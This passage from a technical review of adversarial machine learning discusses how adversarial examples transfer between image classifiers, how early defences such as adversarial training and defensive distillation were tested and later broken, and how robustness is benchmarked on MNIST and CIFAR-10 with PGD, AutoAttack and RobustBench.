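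Larger perturbations again caused many more errors. On a convolutional network that Papernot and colleagues trained locally, examples made with a substitute of the same architecture caused an error rate of 22% at ε = 0.25, 76% at 0.4 and 85% at 0.5. The last figure means little, because a limit of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every pixel the same mid-grey and erase the digit. With their saliency-map attack, which they kept running after the substitute's prediction had changed, the average transfer rate rose from 14.7% with 7.14% of the pixels changed to 55.5% with 28.57% changed. People had trouble recognising digits altered that much, so some of the extra errors may be on images that no longer have a clear label.

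Papernot and colleagues conclude that the substitute's architecture has a limited effect, but their figures at ε = 0.4 suggest a moderate one. Transfer rates were between 61% and 76% for substitutes with convolutional layers, and between 43% and 54% for the three without.

### Transfer between kinds of learning algorithm

*Transferability in Machine Learning* also tested models that are not neural networks. A support vector machine (SVM) separates classes with the widest possible margin, a decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to individual pixels, and a nearest-neighbour classifier gives an image the label of the most similar training image. The last two have no useful gradient, so Papernot and colleagues attacked a smoothed version of the nearest-neighbour classifier and searched the tree for a nearby branch with a different label.

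Five models of each kind were first trained on separate sets of 10,000 digits. With FGSM at ε = 0.3, examples made on one logistic regression model fooled the other four more than 94% of the time. For deep networks the rate was at least 49%. Transfer was weaker among SVMs, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers.

The test of transfer between different kinds of model used one model of each kind, trained on 50,000 digits, and ε = 0.25 for FGSM. An SVM misclassified 91.43% of the examples made on logistic regression, and a decision tree misclassified 87.42%. The deep network was the hardest to fool, with error rates between 0.82% and 38.27% depending on the source model. A vote among all five models did not help much, since it still misclassified 44.14% of the examples made on logistic regression.

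The lowest error rates may be due to small perturbations. Papernot and colleagues matched the average change per pixel for most attacks, at 11.5% of the full range, but the attack on decision trees changed pixels by only 1.05% on average, which puts its examples at a disadvantage on other models. The comparison supports the claim that transfer is not limited to neural networks, but it does not rank the source models fairly.

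### What causes transfer

Papernot and colleagues looked for a cause in the gradients. FGSM uses only their signs, so two models with the same signs at every pixel would receive the same perturbation. If the tested model is close to linear around the image and has input gradient $g$, a perturbation made on another model raises its loss by

$$\epsilon \sum_i s_i\,|g_i| = (2q - 1)\,\epsilon\,\|g\|_1$$

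where $s_i$ is 1 if the signs agree at pixel $i$ and −1 if they differ, and $q$ is the share of the total gradient magnitude on pixels where they agree. With $q = 0.7$, the borrowed perturbation has 40% of the effect of a direct attack, so it needs an ε 2.5 times as large to do the same damage. With $q = 0.5$, it has no effect.

On 10,000 test digits, the gradient signs of each substitute and its target were far from independent. A chi-square test gave scores above 61,000 for every substitute, compared with 596 for random signs. The scores do not predict transfer, since the substitute with the highest transfer rate had the lowest score. The signs agreed mostly on the central pixels, where the digits are, and agreement grew as the substitute trained. Substitutes that transferred less well had fewer pixels where the signs often agreed. These results describe how transfer happens but not why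 separately trained models develop similar gradients.

The similarity may come from the data. The 2020 survey cites a 2019 proposal by Ilyas and colleagues that datasets contain non-robust features, patterns that help predict the label but that a small perturbation can change. Models trained on the same data would learn some of the same patterns, whatever their architecture. This fits the split-dataset experiment, in which shared images mattered more than shared layers.

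In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trace transfer to interference between features stored in superposition. Gorton and Lewis also link this interference to adversarial vulnerability. Correlations in the training data influence which features overlap, so models trained on similar data develop similar weaknesses. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues tested this on an artificial task where they could compute the correct label after every perturbation. Transfer rose from 5% to 98% as different models arranged their features more similarly.

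There is strong evidence that superposition causes vulnerability in the artificial task, where a narrow layer forces the features to overlap. For image classifiers, including ones trained on CIFAR-10, Stevinson and colleagues showed that successful attacks have the structure their theory predicts. They describe superposition as a sufficient but not necessary cause of vulnerability. It is less clear how far superposition explains the MNIST results of 2013, since a network with ten classes and 100 units in its last hidden layer has room to keep the class directions apart.

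Recent measurements also suggest that ordinary networks share fewer weaknesses than the early results implied. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that different ordinary classifiers have almost no similarity in the input regions they are sensitive to, and that attacks transfer weakly between them. Adversarially trained classifiers showed more similarity and stronger transfer. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that perturbations made on an ordinary network tend to be specific to that network, except between close relatives such as smaller and larger versions of the same design. If every network resembled one shared linear classifier, transfer should not depend so much on the pair of models.

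### Transfer rates and white-box scores

A transfer rate, unlike a white-box score, estimates what an attacker can do without the model's parameters. Keeping the parameters secret gave the hosted MNIST classifiers little protection at ε = 0.3.

A low transfer rate is weak evidence of robustness. The 100-100-10 network misclassified 2% of the examples made on one softmax model and 48.1% of those made on another, while a direct attack with an average distortion of 0.058 always succeeded. A test using only the first softmax model as the source would have made the network look almost immune. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) makes the same point about programs that detect faked images and video. Transfer there depended heavily on the pair of detectors and was strongly associated with shared pretraining, so a low rate could mean only that the source and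 target were poorly matched.

A high transfer rate is more informative because, like the error rate under any other attack, it is a lower bound on the model's true adversarial error rate. If transferred examples succeed more often than a direct attack of the same size, the direct attack has missed some adversarial examples. This can happen through gradient masking, in which the model's gradients no longer guide an attack to nearby adversarial examples. Papernot and colleagues found this pattern in networks trained with defensive distillation, which resisted direct FGSM attacks but not examples from a substitute model.

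## Defences as first reported and as measured again

The researchers who proposed the first defences mostly tested them with an existing attack, without adapting it to the defence. Many of the scores were impressive, but they usually got worse when someone adapted the attack or tried a different one.

### Adversarial training with FGSM

Szegedy and colleagues had already trained a network on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial images, but L-BFGS was too slow for extensive experiments. FGSM needs only one extra gradient per image, so Goodfellow and colleagues could make new adversarial examples at every training step. They minimised

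$$\tilde{J}(\theta, x, y) = \alpha J(\theta, x, y) + (1 - \alpha)\, J\left(\theta,\; x + \epsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)),\; y\right)$$

with α = 0.5, so an ordinary image and its adversarial copy counted equally. This value was their first guess, and they tried no other. The attack always uses the current weights, so the network cannot succeed by memorising a fixed set of adversarial images.

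Adversarial training first reduced a maxout network's error on unaltered MNIST digits from 0.94% to 0.84%, a difference of only ten digits in the test set. Goodfellow and colleagues then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer and used the error on adversarial validation images to decide when to stop training, because the error on unaltered ones had levelled off early. The larger network overfitted slightly without adversarial training and had an error rate of 1.14%. Five runs with adversarial training gave 0.77% four times and 0.83% once, averaging 0.782%. Adversarial training thus cut the larger network's error on unaltered digits by almost a third, which is better evidence of a benefit than the first comparison.

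The effect on adversarial examples was much larger. All the figures below are for FGSM at ε = 0.25, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Measurement | Ordinary maxout network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Error on examples made on the same network | 89.4% | 17.9% |
| Error on examples made on the other network | 40.9% | 19.6% |
| Average confidence on mistakes | 97.6% | 81.4% |

The 17.9% error rate was probably measured on the larger network, because Goodfellow and colleagues report it after describing the change in size. It is still more than 20 times the rate on unaltered digits. The network was still confident in its remaining mistakes, though less so than before.

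The transfer results show that the direct attack's 17.9% error rate understates how often the adversarially trained network can be fooled. Examples made with the ordinary network's gradient caused an error rate of 19.6% on the trained network, slightly more than examples made with its own gradient. If both rates cover the full test set, the direct attack failed on at least 170 digits for which an adversarial example existed within the same limit.

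### What FGSM training rewards

Logistic regression shows exactly what adversarial training changes. FGSM lowers every margin by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, so training on the worst perturbation means minimising the average of

$$\log\left(1 + e^{\,\epsilon \|w\|_1 - y(w^\top x + b)}\right)$$

The formula printed in the 2014 paper multiplies the penalty by $y$ as well, which would make the perturbation help the model on one of the two classes.

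The penalty in adversarial training resembles L1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of $\|w\|_1$ to the loss. But the adversarial penalty only reduces the margin, so it has almost no effect on an image whose margin is already large, whereas weight decay keeps shrinking the weights however well the model performs. Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial training of maxout networks worked well with ε = 0.25, while a weight-decay coefficient of 0.0025 on the first layer was too strong and left the training error above 5%.

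For deep networks, Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, start from the ideal goal of minimising the highest loss that any permitted perturbation can cause:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\|\eta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} J(\theta, x + \eta, y)$$

The inner maximum is hard to compute, so they replace the loss with its linear approximation at $x$. The worst perturbation is then the FGSM one, and the problem becomes

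$$\min_\theta \; J(\theta, x, y) + \epsilon\,\|\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\|_1$$

With α = 0.5, the same approximation gives half this penalty. FGSM training therefore roughly penalises a steep loss at the training images. A network can reduce the penalty by moving its decision boundary further from the images, but it can also do so by flattening the loss close to each image while barely moving the boundary.

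At ε = 0.25 the linear approximation is crude, and the training objective measures the actual loss after the full step. This still tests only one perturbation per image, computed from the gradient at the original image. The network can classify that perturbed image correctly and still misclassify others within the same limit. Researchers began to address this in 2017 by training on multi-step attacks.

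Goodfellow and colleagues also tried perturbing a network's hidden layers instead of its input. Training reduced the adversarial loss by making the outputs of hidden units with no upper limit much larger, so a perturbation of fixed size became relatively small. They concluded that it is usually better to perturb the input, whose scale the network can't change.

### Training on random noise

Goodfellow and colleagues also trained maxout networks on images with random noise added, to check whether any perturbation of this size would have the same benefit. In one version they randomly added or subtracted ε at every pixel, and in the other they drew each pixel's change uniformly between −ε and ε.

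| Training | FGSM error | Average confidence on mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Random +ε or −ε at each pixel | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| Uniform noise between −ε and ε | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| Adversarial | 17.9% | 81.4% |

The first kind of noise changes every pixel by exactly as much as FGSM does and differs only in the pattern of signs, yet it reduced the error rate by just three percentage points. Almost all of the benefit of adversarial training must therefore come from the direction of the perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues describe adversarial training as searching for the hardest examples among all the noisy images and training only on those.

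### Networks that fit the attack they trained on

An attack used in training is a poor test of the trained network, because the network may have learned to resist that attack in particular. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found signs of this when they fine-tuned four networks for five passes on only perturbed images, which stayed the same throughout. One version used images perturbed by DeepFool, which looks for the nearest decision boundary, and the other used images perturbed by FGSM.

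Fine-tuning on DeepFool images raised the average distance to the decision boundary, relative to the length of the image, by 50% on the MNIST networks and by about 40% on network-in-network. Fine-tuning on FGSM images could reduce it. The FGSM images also made every network less accurate on ordinary test images:

| Network | Test error before | After DeepFool images | After FGSM images |
|---|---|---|---|
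| LeNet, MNIST | 1% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| 500-150-10, MNIST | 1.7% | 1.5% | 4.9% |
| Network-in-network, CIFAR-10 | 11.5% | 11.2% | 21.2% |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 22.6% | 20.0% | 28.6% |

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute the damage to the size of the FGSM perturbations, whose norm was as large as the image's own in their measurements on the MNIST LeNet. To test this explanation, they doubled and tripled the DeepFool perturbations before fine-tuning, and the networks again became less robust.

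These results are compatible with the fall in error from 89.4% to 17.9%, because Goodfellow and colleagues mixed in ordinary images and regenerated the adversarial ones at every step, while the DeepFool experiment did neither. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also fine-tuned network-in-network on FGSM images at a lower learning rate and tracked its robustness with both FGSM and DeepFool. The FGSM measurements overstated the improvement and missed a loss of robustness after the first pass.

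But the 50% gain has the same weakness, because DeepFool both generated the training images and served as the test. The improvement might have been smaller against a different attack.

Bastani and colleagues tested for this directly. They fine-tuned one copy of a LeNet on L-BFGS examples and another on examples from their linear program, which searches the region around an image where the network is exactly linear. Then they attacked each copy with both methods. The adversarial frequencies below are for ε = 20 out of 255.

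| Network, after two rounds of fine-tuning | Accuracy | Frequency by L-BFGS | Frequency by linear program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original LeNet | 99.08% | 1.32% | 7.15% |
| Fine-tuned on L-BFGS examples | 99.15% | 0.99% | 6.97% |
| Fine-tuned on linear-program examples | 99.23% | 1.12% | 5.03% |

The copy trained on L-BFGS examples had a quarter fewer vulnerable images than the original when measured with L-BFGS, but only 2.5% fewer when measured with the linear program. Bastani and colleagues conclude that the copy had overfitted to L-BFGS.

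They correctly consider their own copy more robust by both measures, but it improved most against the attack it was trained on. Its adversarial frequency fell by 30% when measured with the linear program and by 15% when measured with L-BFGS, and the second drop amounts to only 20 of the 10,000 test images.

The two sets of training examples also differed in confidence. The new label needed a lead of at least 3.0 in the logits for the linear-program examples but only 0.15 for the L-BFGS examples, because L-BFGS found far fewer examples when the required lead was larger. Examples further past the decision boundary may be better for training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the attack.

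On CIFAR-10, one round of fine-tuning did little to protect the network-in-network, even against the linear-programming attack used in training. The attack found adversarial examples for 61.5% of images before fine-tuning and 59.6% after, while accuracy fell from 91.31% to 90.35%.

### Cleaning the image first

Gu and Rigazio tried to remove the perturbation before the image reached the classifier. On their MNIST convolutional network, a wide blur reduced the error on adversarial examples from 100% to 43.8% but raised the error on unaltered digits from 0.9% to 4.0%.

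They had much more success with an autoencoder, a network that they trained to turn adversarial examples back into the original images and to leave ordinary images unchanged. It worked on new images, and even on examples made for a different classifier. In every combination of classifiers, it corrected at least 90% of the adversarial errors. The worst combination left an error rate of 9.2%. An autoencoder trained on the convolutional network's own adversarial examples reduced that network's error to 2.6%.

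The adversarial examples in this test targeted only the classifier. But an autoencoder followed by a classifier is a longer network, and an attacker can compute gradients through all of it. When Gu and Rigazio attacked the combination, they needed much smaller perturbations than when they attacked the classifier alone.

| Network | Error after cleaning | Distortion, classifier alone | Distortion, autoencoder and classifier |
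|---|---|---|---|
| 100-100-10 | 2.3% | 0.084 | 0.049 |
| 200-200-10 | 2.2% | 0.087 | 0.051 |
| Autoencoder-based, 400-10 | 2.7% | 0.098 | 0.043 |
| Convolutional | 2.6% | 0.095 | 0.038 |

For the convolutional network, the average distortion fell by 60%, from 0.095 to 0.038, so the defence had made the system more vulnerable to attackers who knew about it. Gu and Rigazio suggest that the autoencoder has weaknesses of its own because it was not trained to preserve the label. A second version, trained only to remove Gaussian noise, also corrected most adversarial errors but had the same problem.

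They concluded that a defence has to train the whole network together. Their proposal, the deep contractive network, adds a penalty on how strongly the output $y$ responds to the input $x$:

$$\sum_i \left( L(t^{(i)}, y^{(i)}) + \lambda \left\| \frac{\partial y^{(i)}}{\partial x^{(i)}} \right\|_2 \right)$$

where $L$ is the usual loss and $t$ the correct output. This is expensive to compute for a deep network, so in practice they penalised the response of each layer to the layer before it.

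| Network | Distortion, ordinary | Distortion, contractive | Test error, ordinary | Test error, contractive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100-100-10 | 0.084 | 0.107 | 1.8% | 2.3% |
| 200-200-10 | 0.087 | 0.102 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Autoencoder-based, 400-10 | 0.098 | 0.106 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Convolutional | 0.095 | 0.106 | 0.9% | 1.2% |

With the penalty on gradients, the L-BFGS attack still succeeded on every image, but it needed 8% to 27% more distortion. On the convolutional network, the distortion rose by 12%, and errors on ordinary digits rose by a third. The attack gives only an upper bound on the smallest distortion that would work. Shrinking the gradients may also make the attack less accurate, so the real gains could be smaller.

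Adding Gaussian noise to the input and hidden layers during training gave much of the same gain without the contractive penalty. On the 200-200-10 network, it raised the distortion from 0.087 to 0.099, compared with 0.102 for the contractive version. Noise was almost useless in the maxout experiments in the previous section, but those measured the error rate under FGSM at ε = 0.25. That attack changes pixels by a root-mean-square of 0.25, far more than either 0.087 or 0.099, so the error rate would probably not show such a small improvement.

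### Defensive distillation

The most successful defence of the period, by its first scores, was defensive distillation. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, adapted it from a method for compressing a large network into a small one. It uses a softmax with an extra parameter, the temperature $T$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

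A high temperature evens out the probabilities. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at the usual temperature of 1, but 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32 at a temperature of 20. The defence has four steps:

1. Train a network on the ordinary labels at a high temperature.
2. Record the probabilities it gives each training image. These are the soft labels.
3. Train a second network of the same design on the soft labels, at the same temperature.
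4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network to classify new images.

Papernot and colleagues expected two benefits. The second network could learn from a soft label of 60% for 7 and 40% for 1 that a badly written 7 resembles a 1, which might stop it from fitting the training images too closely. They also showed that, for fixed logits, a higher temperature makes the probabilities less sensitive to the pixels. They believed this lower sensitivity would remain in the weights after the temperature returned to 1, though they said this needed further analysis.

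They tested the defence with their own saliency-map attack. For each dataset, they took 100 images and tried to get each one misclassified as each of the nine incorrect classes, changing at most 112 input values per attempt.

| Temperature | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
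| 50 | 1.45% | 6.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

At a temperature of 100, only about four of the 900 attacks on MNIST succeeded. On CIFAR-10, the success rate was just above the 5% that the paper's conclusion claims. Accuracy on ordinary images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points at every temperature.

Papernot and colleagues also reported that distillation increased the smallest number of pixels an attacker had to change on MNIST, from 1.55% to about 14% of the image. But their attack stopped at 112 pixels, or 14.3% of the image. If that limit applied to this measurement and they counted failed attacks as needing 112 pixels, the 14% figure mostly reflects the limit.

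The paper on defensive distillation acknowledged that other attacks might work better and left those tests to future work. It still argued that distillation would not start an arms race, because existing attacks were designed to be close to optimal for any network and there was no clear way for an attacker to adapt.

### How large logits hid the gradient

Training at a high temperature makes the logits larger, but the argument about temperature depends on their staying fixed. The training loss depends on the logits $z$ only through the ratio $z/T$, so at $T = 100$ the network learns logits about 100 times as large to produce the same probabilities. In one comparison, the sum of the logits' magnitudes averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one.

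When the temperature returns to 1, those logits go into the ordinary softmax. If one class's logit exceeds another's by 500, its confidence is 99.3% at $T = 100$, but at $T = 1$ the other class has a probability of about $10^{-217}$. The 32-bit numbers used for these calculations cannot represent anything that small, so both the probability and its gradient become exactly zero, and an attack that relies on this gradient cannot tell which way to change the input.

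Multiplying every logit by 100 does not remove the adversarial examples, because a decision boundary lies where two logits are equal, and scaling both by the same factor does not move it.

Some of the original results already pointed to this explanation. Papernot and colleagues reported gradients below $10^{-40}$ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at $T = 100$, compared with 8 images for the undistilled network. They interpreted the smaller gradients as a sign that the model was smoother. Their measure of confidence on CIFAR-10, which counted wrong answers as zero, reached 81.06% at $T = 20$. Accuracy at the same temperature was 81.39%, so average confidence on correct answers must have been about 99.6%.

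They had also tried replacing the soft labels with fixed ones that give the correct class 0.9, and the attack then succeeded 86% of the time. They took this as evidence that the soft labels' information about similar classes mattered. But these fixed labels don't make the logits 100 times larger, so the result fits the other explanation just as well.

### The 2016 attacks on distillation

In July 2016, Carlini and Wagner published *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, in which they adapted the saliency-map attack to allow for the large logits of distilled networks and made two smaller changes. On an MNIST network distilled at $T = 100$, the adapted attack produced the chosen label in 96.4% of cases and changed 36.4 pixels on average, which they give as 4.7% of the image. On an ordinary network, it succeeded in 86% of cases and changed 45 pixels on average. They point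 out that they had tuned the attack to distilled networks, so the difference does not show that distillation made the network weaker.

In August, Carlini and Wagner extended the result to CIFAR-10 and to all three distance measures, using the new attacks they had designed for ordinary networks. The attacks succeeded on every image. The table gives the average distance for a random target label, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

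| Distance | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner say that distillation "added almost no value", which is fair for MNIST, where the distances rose by 12% to 25%. On CIFAR-10, the L2 and L∞ distances rose by about 80%, a larger relative gain than the contractive penalty achieved on MNIST. But the L∞ distance was still only 0.023, or about 6 levels out of 255, which is too small to be useful protection. The comparison used one network of each kind per dataset, so some of the difference could come from differences in training.

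Carlini and Wagner varied the distillation temperature from 1 to 100 on MNIST. The original saliency-map attack became less successful as the temperature rose, as Papernot and colleagues had found. With the new L2 attack, the correlation between temperature and the average distance to an adversarial example was −0.05. If distillation had made the networks more robust, higher temperatures should have increased that distance.

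FGSM fails on distilled networks because their large logits make the gradient zero. Dividing the logits by the temperature restores the gradient, but FGSM still failed, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. Large logits therefore do not account for every failed attack, although the stronger attacks show that adversarial examples exist.

Carlini and Wagner also broke distillation without using the distilled network's gradients. They made adversarial examples on an ordinary MNIST network, requiring the target class's logit to exceed all others by a chosen margin. Between two ordinary networks trained on separate halves of the data, nearly all examples transferred once the margin reached 20. Transfer to a distilled network required a margin of 40. A larger margin requires a larger perturbation, so distillation made transfer somewhat harder.

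### Gradient masking and the rules for testing defences

Distillation caused an extreme form of gradient masking by reducing most gradients to zero. A gradient can also have a normal size but point in a direction that does not help the attacker, which probably explains why transferred examples fooled the FGSM-trained network more often than the direct attack did. That network was still far more robust to both attacks than an ordinary one, so a defence can mask gradients and also bring real improvement, and a single error rate cannot distinguish the two effects.

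These failures led to the practical advice that a defence should be tested against an attacker who knows about it. Such an attacker would target an autoencoder and its classifier together, and would try other attacks on a network fine-tuned on only one. Bastani and colleagues criticised several earlier papers for testing only with the attack used in training. After breaking distillation, Carlini and Wagner advised researchers to find out why an existing attack fails on their defence. If the reason is superficial, a small change to the attack may be enough to break the defence.

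Carlini and Wagner added two tests. The first is to run a powerful attack, at minimum an L2 attack, directly on the defended model. They say that a defence which stops their L2 attack will also stop their L0 and L∞ attacks. This is convincing for the L0 attack, which runs the L2 attack repeatedly, but the L∞ attack is a separate search, and they don't prove that the claim holds for it.

The second test is to make high-confidence adversarial examples on an undefended model and show that they fail on the defended one. A model that is robust at a given perturbation size must resist every example within that size, including those made on another model. The test works even if the defence blocks gradients completely, because the attacker doesn't use the defended model's gradients. Researchers must also report the size of the perturbations, because higher-confidence examples require larger ones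 and any classifier will fail if the change is large enough.

A defence that passes both tests may still fail against an untried attack. Carlini and Wagner accept that nobody can test against every future attack, but ask designers to explain why existing attacks cannot be adapted. Papernot and colleagues had offered such an explanation for distillation, wrongly arguing that existing attacks were already close to optimal.

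## MNIST and CIFAR-10 as robustness benchmarks today

How well a defence performs can depend on the dataset used to test it. Carlini and Wagner showed this in 2017, in their study of ten methods for detecting adversarial images. One method checked for unusual values along the directions in which ordinary images vary least. It worked on MNIST because the outermost pixels of the images are nearly always blank and the attacks had changed them. It found no such difference on CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no blank border. Carlini and Wagner warned that results on MNIST might not carry over to CIFAR-10, and advised researchers to test on more than MNIST.

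### Rounding away a perturbation

MNIST's second peculiarity, its nearly binary pixels, matters more for tests in L∞ distance. Suppose every pixel is exactly 0 or 1, and an attacker may change each one by at most ε = 0.25. Blank pixels then stay at or below 0.25 and inked pixels at or above 0.75, so rounding at 0.5 before classification restores the original image whatever the attacker did. The same argument works for any ε below 0.5.

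Real MNIST digits also have some grey pixels along the edges of the strokes. An attacker can push a pixel of value $v$ across the threshold only if

$$|v - 0.5| \le \epsilon$$

When MNIST pixels are rounded to 0 or 1, an attacker with ε = 0.25 can change only the few whose original values lie between 0.25 and 0.75. Rounding makes those pixels more fragile, because a change of 0.01 can now flip one from blank to fully inked.

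Rounding offers no such protection against attacks measured in L2 distance. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.25 gives an L2 distance of 7.0, and rounding undoes nearly all of that change. At the same distance, an attacker could instead change about 190 pixels by slightly more than 0.5 each, and rounding would then flip those pixels between black and white. A network can therefore be very robust on MNIST in L∞ distance for a reason that has little to do with recognising digits. Rounding is also useless as a defence on photographs such as those in CIFAR-10.

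### Multi-step adversarial training

The perturbation sizes that later work treats as standard come from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They trained networks on the min–max objective of Lyu and colleagues, which minimises the worst-case loss, but replaced the one-step approximation with a longer search, projected gradient descent (PGD):

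$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

Each round of training works like this:

1. Start from a random point within ε of the training image.
2. Compute the input gradient there, and move every pixel by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Apply the projection Π, which pulls any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value back to that limit.
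4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Update the weights to lower the loss on the resulting image.

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" (2017) trained networks on examples generated by projected gradient descent. On MNIST, it used ε = 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01, with pixel values from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, it used ε = 8 and 7 steps of 2, with pixel values from 0 to 255. An ε of 8 on that scale is 8/255, or about 0.031, on the scale from 0 to 1.

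Step 5 relies on Danskin's theorem, by which the gradient of the loss at the worst perturbation shows how to change the weights to reduce the worst-case loss. PGD may not find the worst perturbation, and the theorem assumes a smoother loss than ReLU networks have. Mądry and colleagues therefore restarted PGD 100,000 times around each of several images to check how much the result depends on the starting point. The searches ended in many different places, but the final losses were very similar. They conjectured that no other attack based on gradients would do much better, so a network that resists PGD should resist all such attacks. The restarts support this only for attacks that search as PGD does, and an isolated perturbation with a much higher loss could still exist.

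The same experiments show that one-step training can fail badly. A CIFAR-10 network trained on FGSM examples correctly classified 95.1% of FGSM examples and 90.3% of ordinary photographs. Its accuracy under PGD at the same ε was 0.0%.

The networks they trained with PGD did much better. The scores below are accuracies on the attacked test images.

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
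|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, as many steps as in training | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| PGD, longest search | 89.3% | 45.8% |

The longest attack used 100 steps from each of 20 starting points on MNIST, and 20 steps on CIFAR-10. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network of the same design was 3.5% accurate under the 20-step attack.

### Thresholds that networks learned

Mądry and colleagues inspected the MNIST network to find out why it was so robust. Its first layer has 32 filters, but training had left only three in use, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter no longer combines neighbouring pixels. It computes

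$$\text{ReLU}(a x - b)$$

for each pixel value $x$ separately. For positive $a$ and $b$, the output is zero whenever $x$ is below $b/a$, so a pixel below $b/a - \epsilon$ produces zero however the attacker changes it. The network had learned a version of the rounding trick. A second network, trained from different random weights, had learned it too.

Two further tests fit this explanation. Accuracy on MNIST dropped sharply when Mądry and colleagues raised ε slightly above the 0.3 used in training, as expected if the thresholds were tuned to that value. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 declined smoothly as ε increased.

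The other test used L2 distance. PGD failed to find adversarial examples even at a distance of 4.5, where the perturbations were large enough to change the digit itself, so the network could not have been as robust as it appeared. A filter whose output is stuck at zero has a gradient of zero, which can stop PGD from finding adversarial examples, a problem called gradient masking. An attack that used only the network's predictions showed it to be much more fragile, though still more robust than an ordinary network. Mądry and colleagues add that later papers, including one by Schott and colleagues, also found that PGD overestimates this network's L2 robustness.

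### AutoAttack and RobustBench

PGD has settings to choose, and a poor choice makes a defence look better than it is. In 2020, Croce and Hein combined four attacks that need no tuning into a standard suite called AutoAttack:

- Two versions of PGD adjust their own step size. One raises the cross-entropy loss. The other uses a ratio of differences between logits, which stays the same if a defence multiplies every logit by 100, as defensive distillation did in effect.
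- A third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
- The fourth, Square Attack, changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help. It uses no gradients, so gradient masking does not stop it.

An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, applies AutoAttack to published defences. In April 2026, its CIFAR-10 table for ε = 8/255 listed 98 defended models and one undefended model. Four of the defended models scored below 2%.

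AutoAttack is a fixed test, so a defence can resist it without being robust. The leaderboard therefore has a second column for the lowest accuracy any attack has achieved against each model. One model based on differential equations scored 71.28% under AutoAttack but 64.20% once the evaluation included adversarial examples generated against the model it was built from. Carlini and Wagner had recommended this transfer test in 2016.

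Even the second column gives only an upper bound on true robust accuracy. A lower bound requires a proof for each image that no perturbation within ε changes the label. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026) describes networks that provide such proofs by limiting how strongly each layer can amplify a change. One model on the leaderboard has both bounds, with a provable accuracy of 32.24% and an AutoAttack accuracy of 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 percentage points. The trade-off is an accuracy of only 44.73% on unperturbed images. The models at the top of the table have no provable lower bound.

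### The current best score

The highest score in the April 2026 table is 73.71%. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained the model with multi-step adversarial training in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). RobustBench gives the same figure in both columns, so it has recorded no attack that does better than AutoAttack on this model.

The model is a WideResNet-94-16, a residual network with 94 layers, each 16 times the usual width. It has an estimated 365 million parameters, extrapolated from the sizes of shallower WideResNets. It was trained on 500 million samples, drawn mostly from 300 million synthetic images, whereas CIFAR-10 itself has 50,000 training images. RobustBench does not count synthetic images as extra data, so it labels the model "no extra data" even though most of the training samples were synthetic.

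| Model | Year | Additional images | Accuracy, unaltered | Robust accuracy, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended WideResNet-28-10 | – | none | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues, WideResNet-34-10 | 2017 | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best entry of 2020, WideResNet-70-16 | 2020 | yes | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Best entry of 2023, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 2023 | 50 million synthetic | 93.27% | 71.07% |
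| Bartoldson and colleagues, WideResNet-94-16 | 2024 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

MeanSparse, a small addition to the same network, raises its score under AutoAttack to 75.28%, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the modified network as the most robust model. An attack adapted to MeanSparse lowers that score to 73.10%, below the score of the network without the addition.

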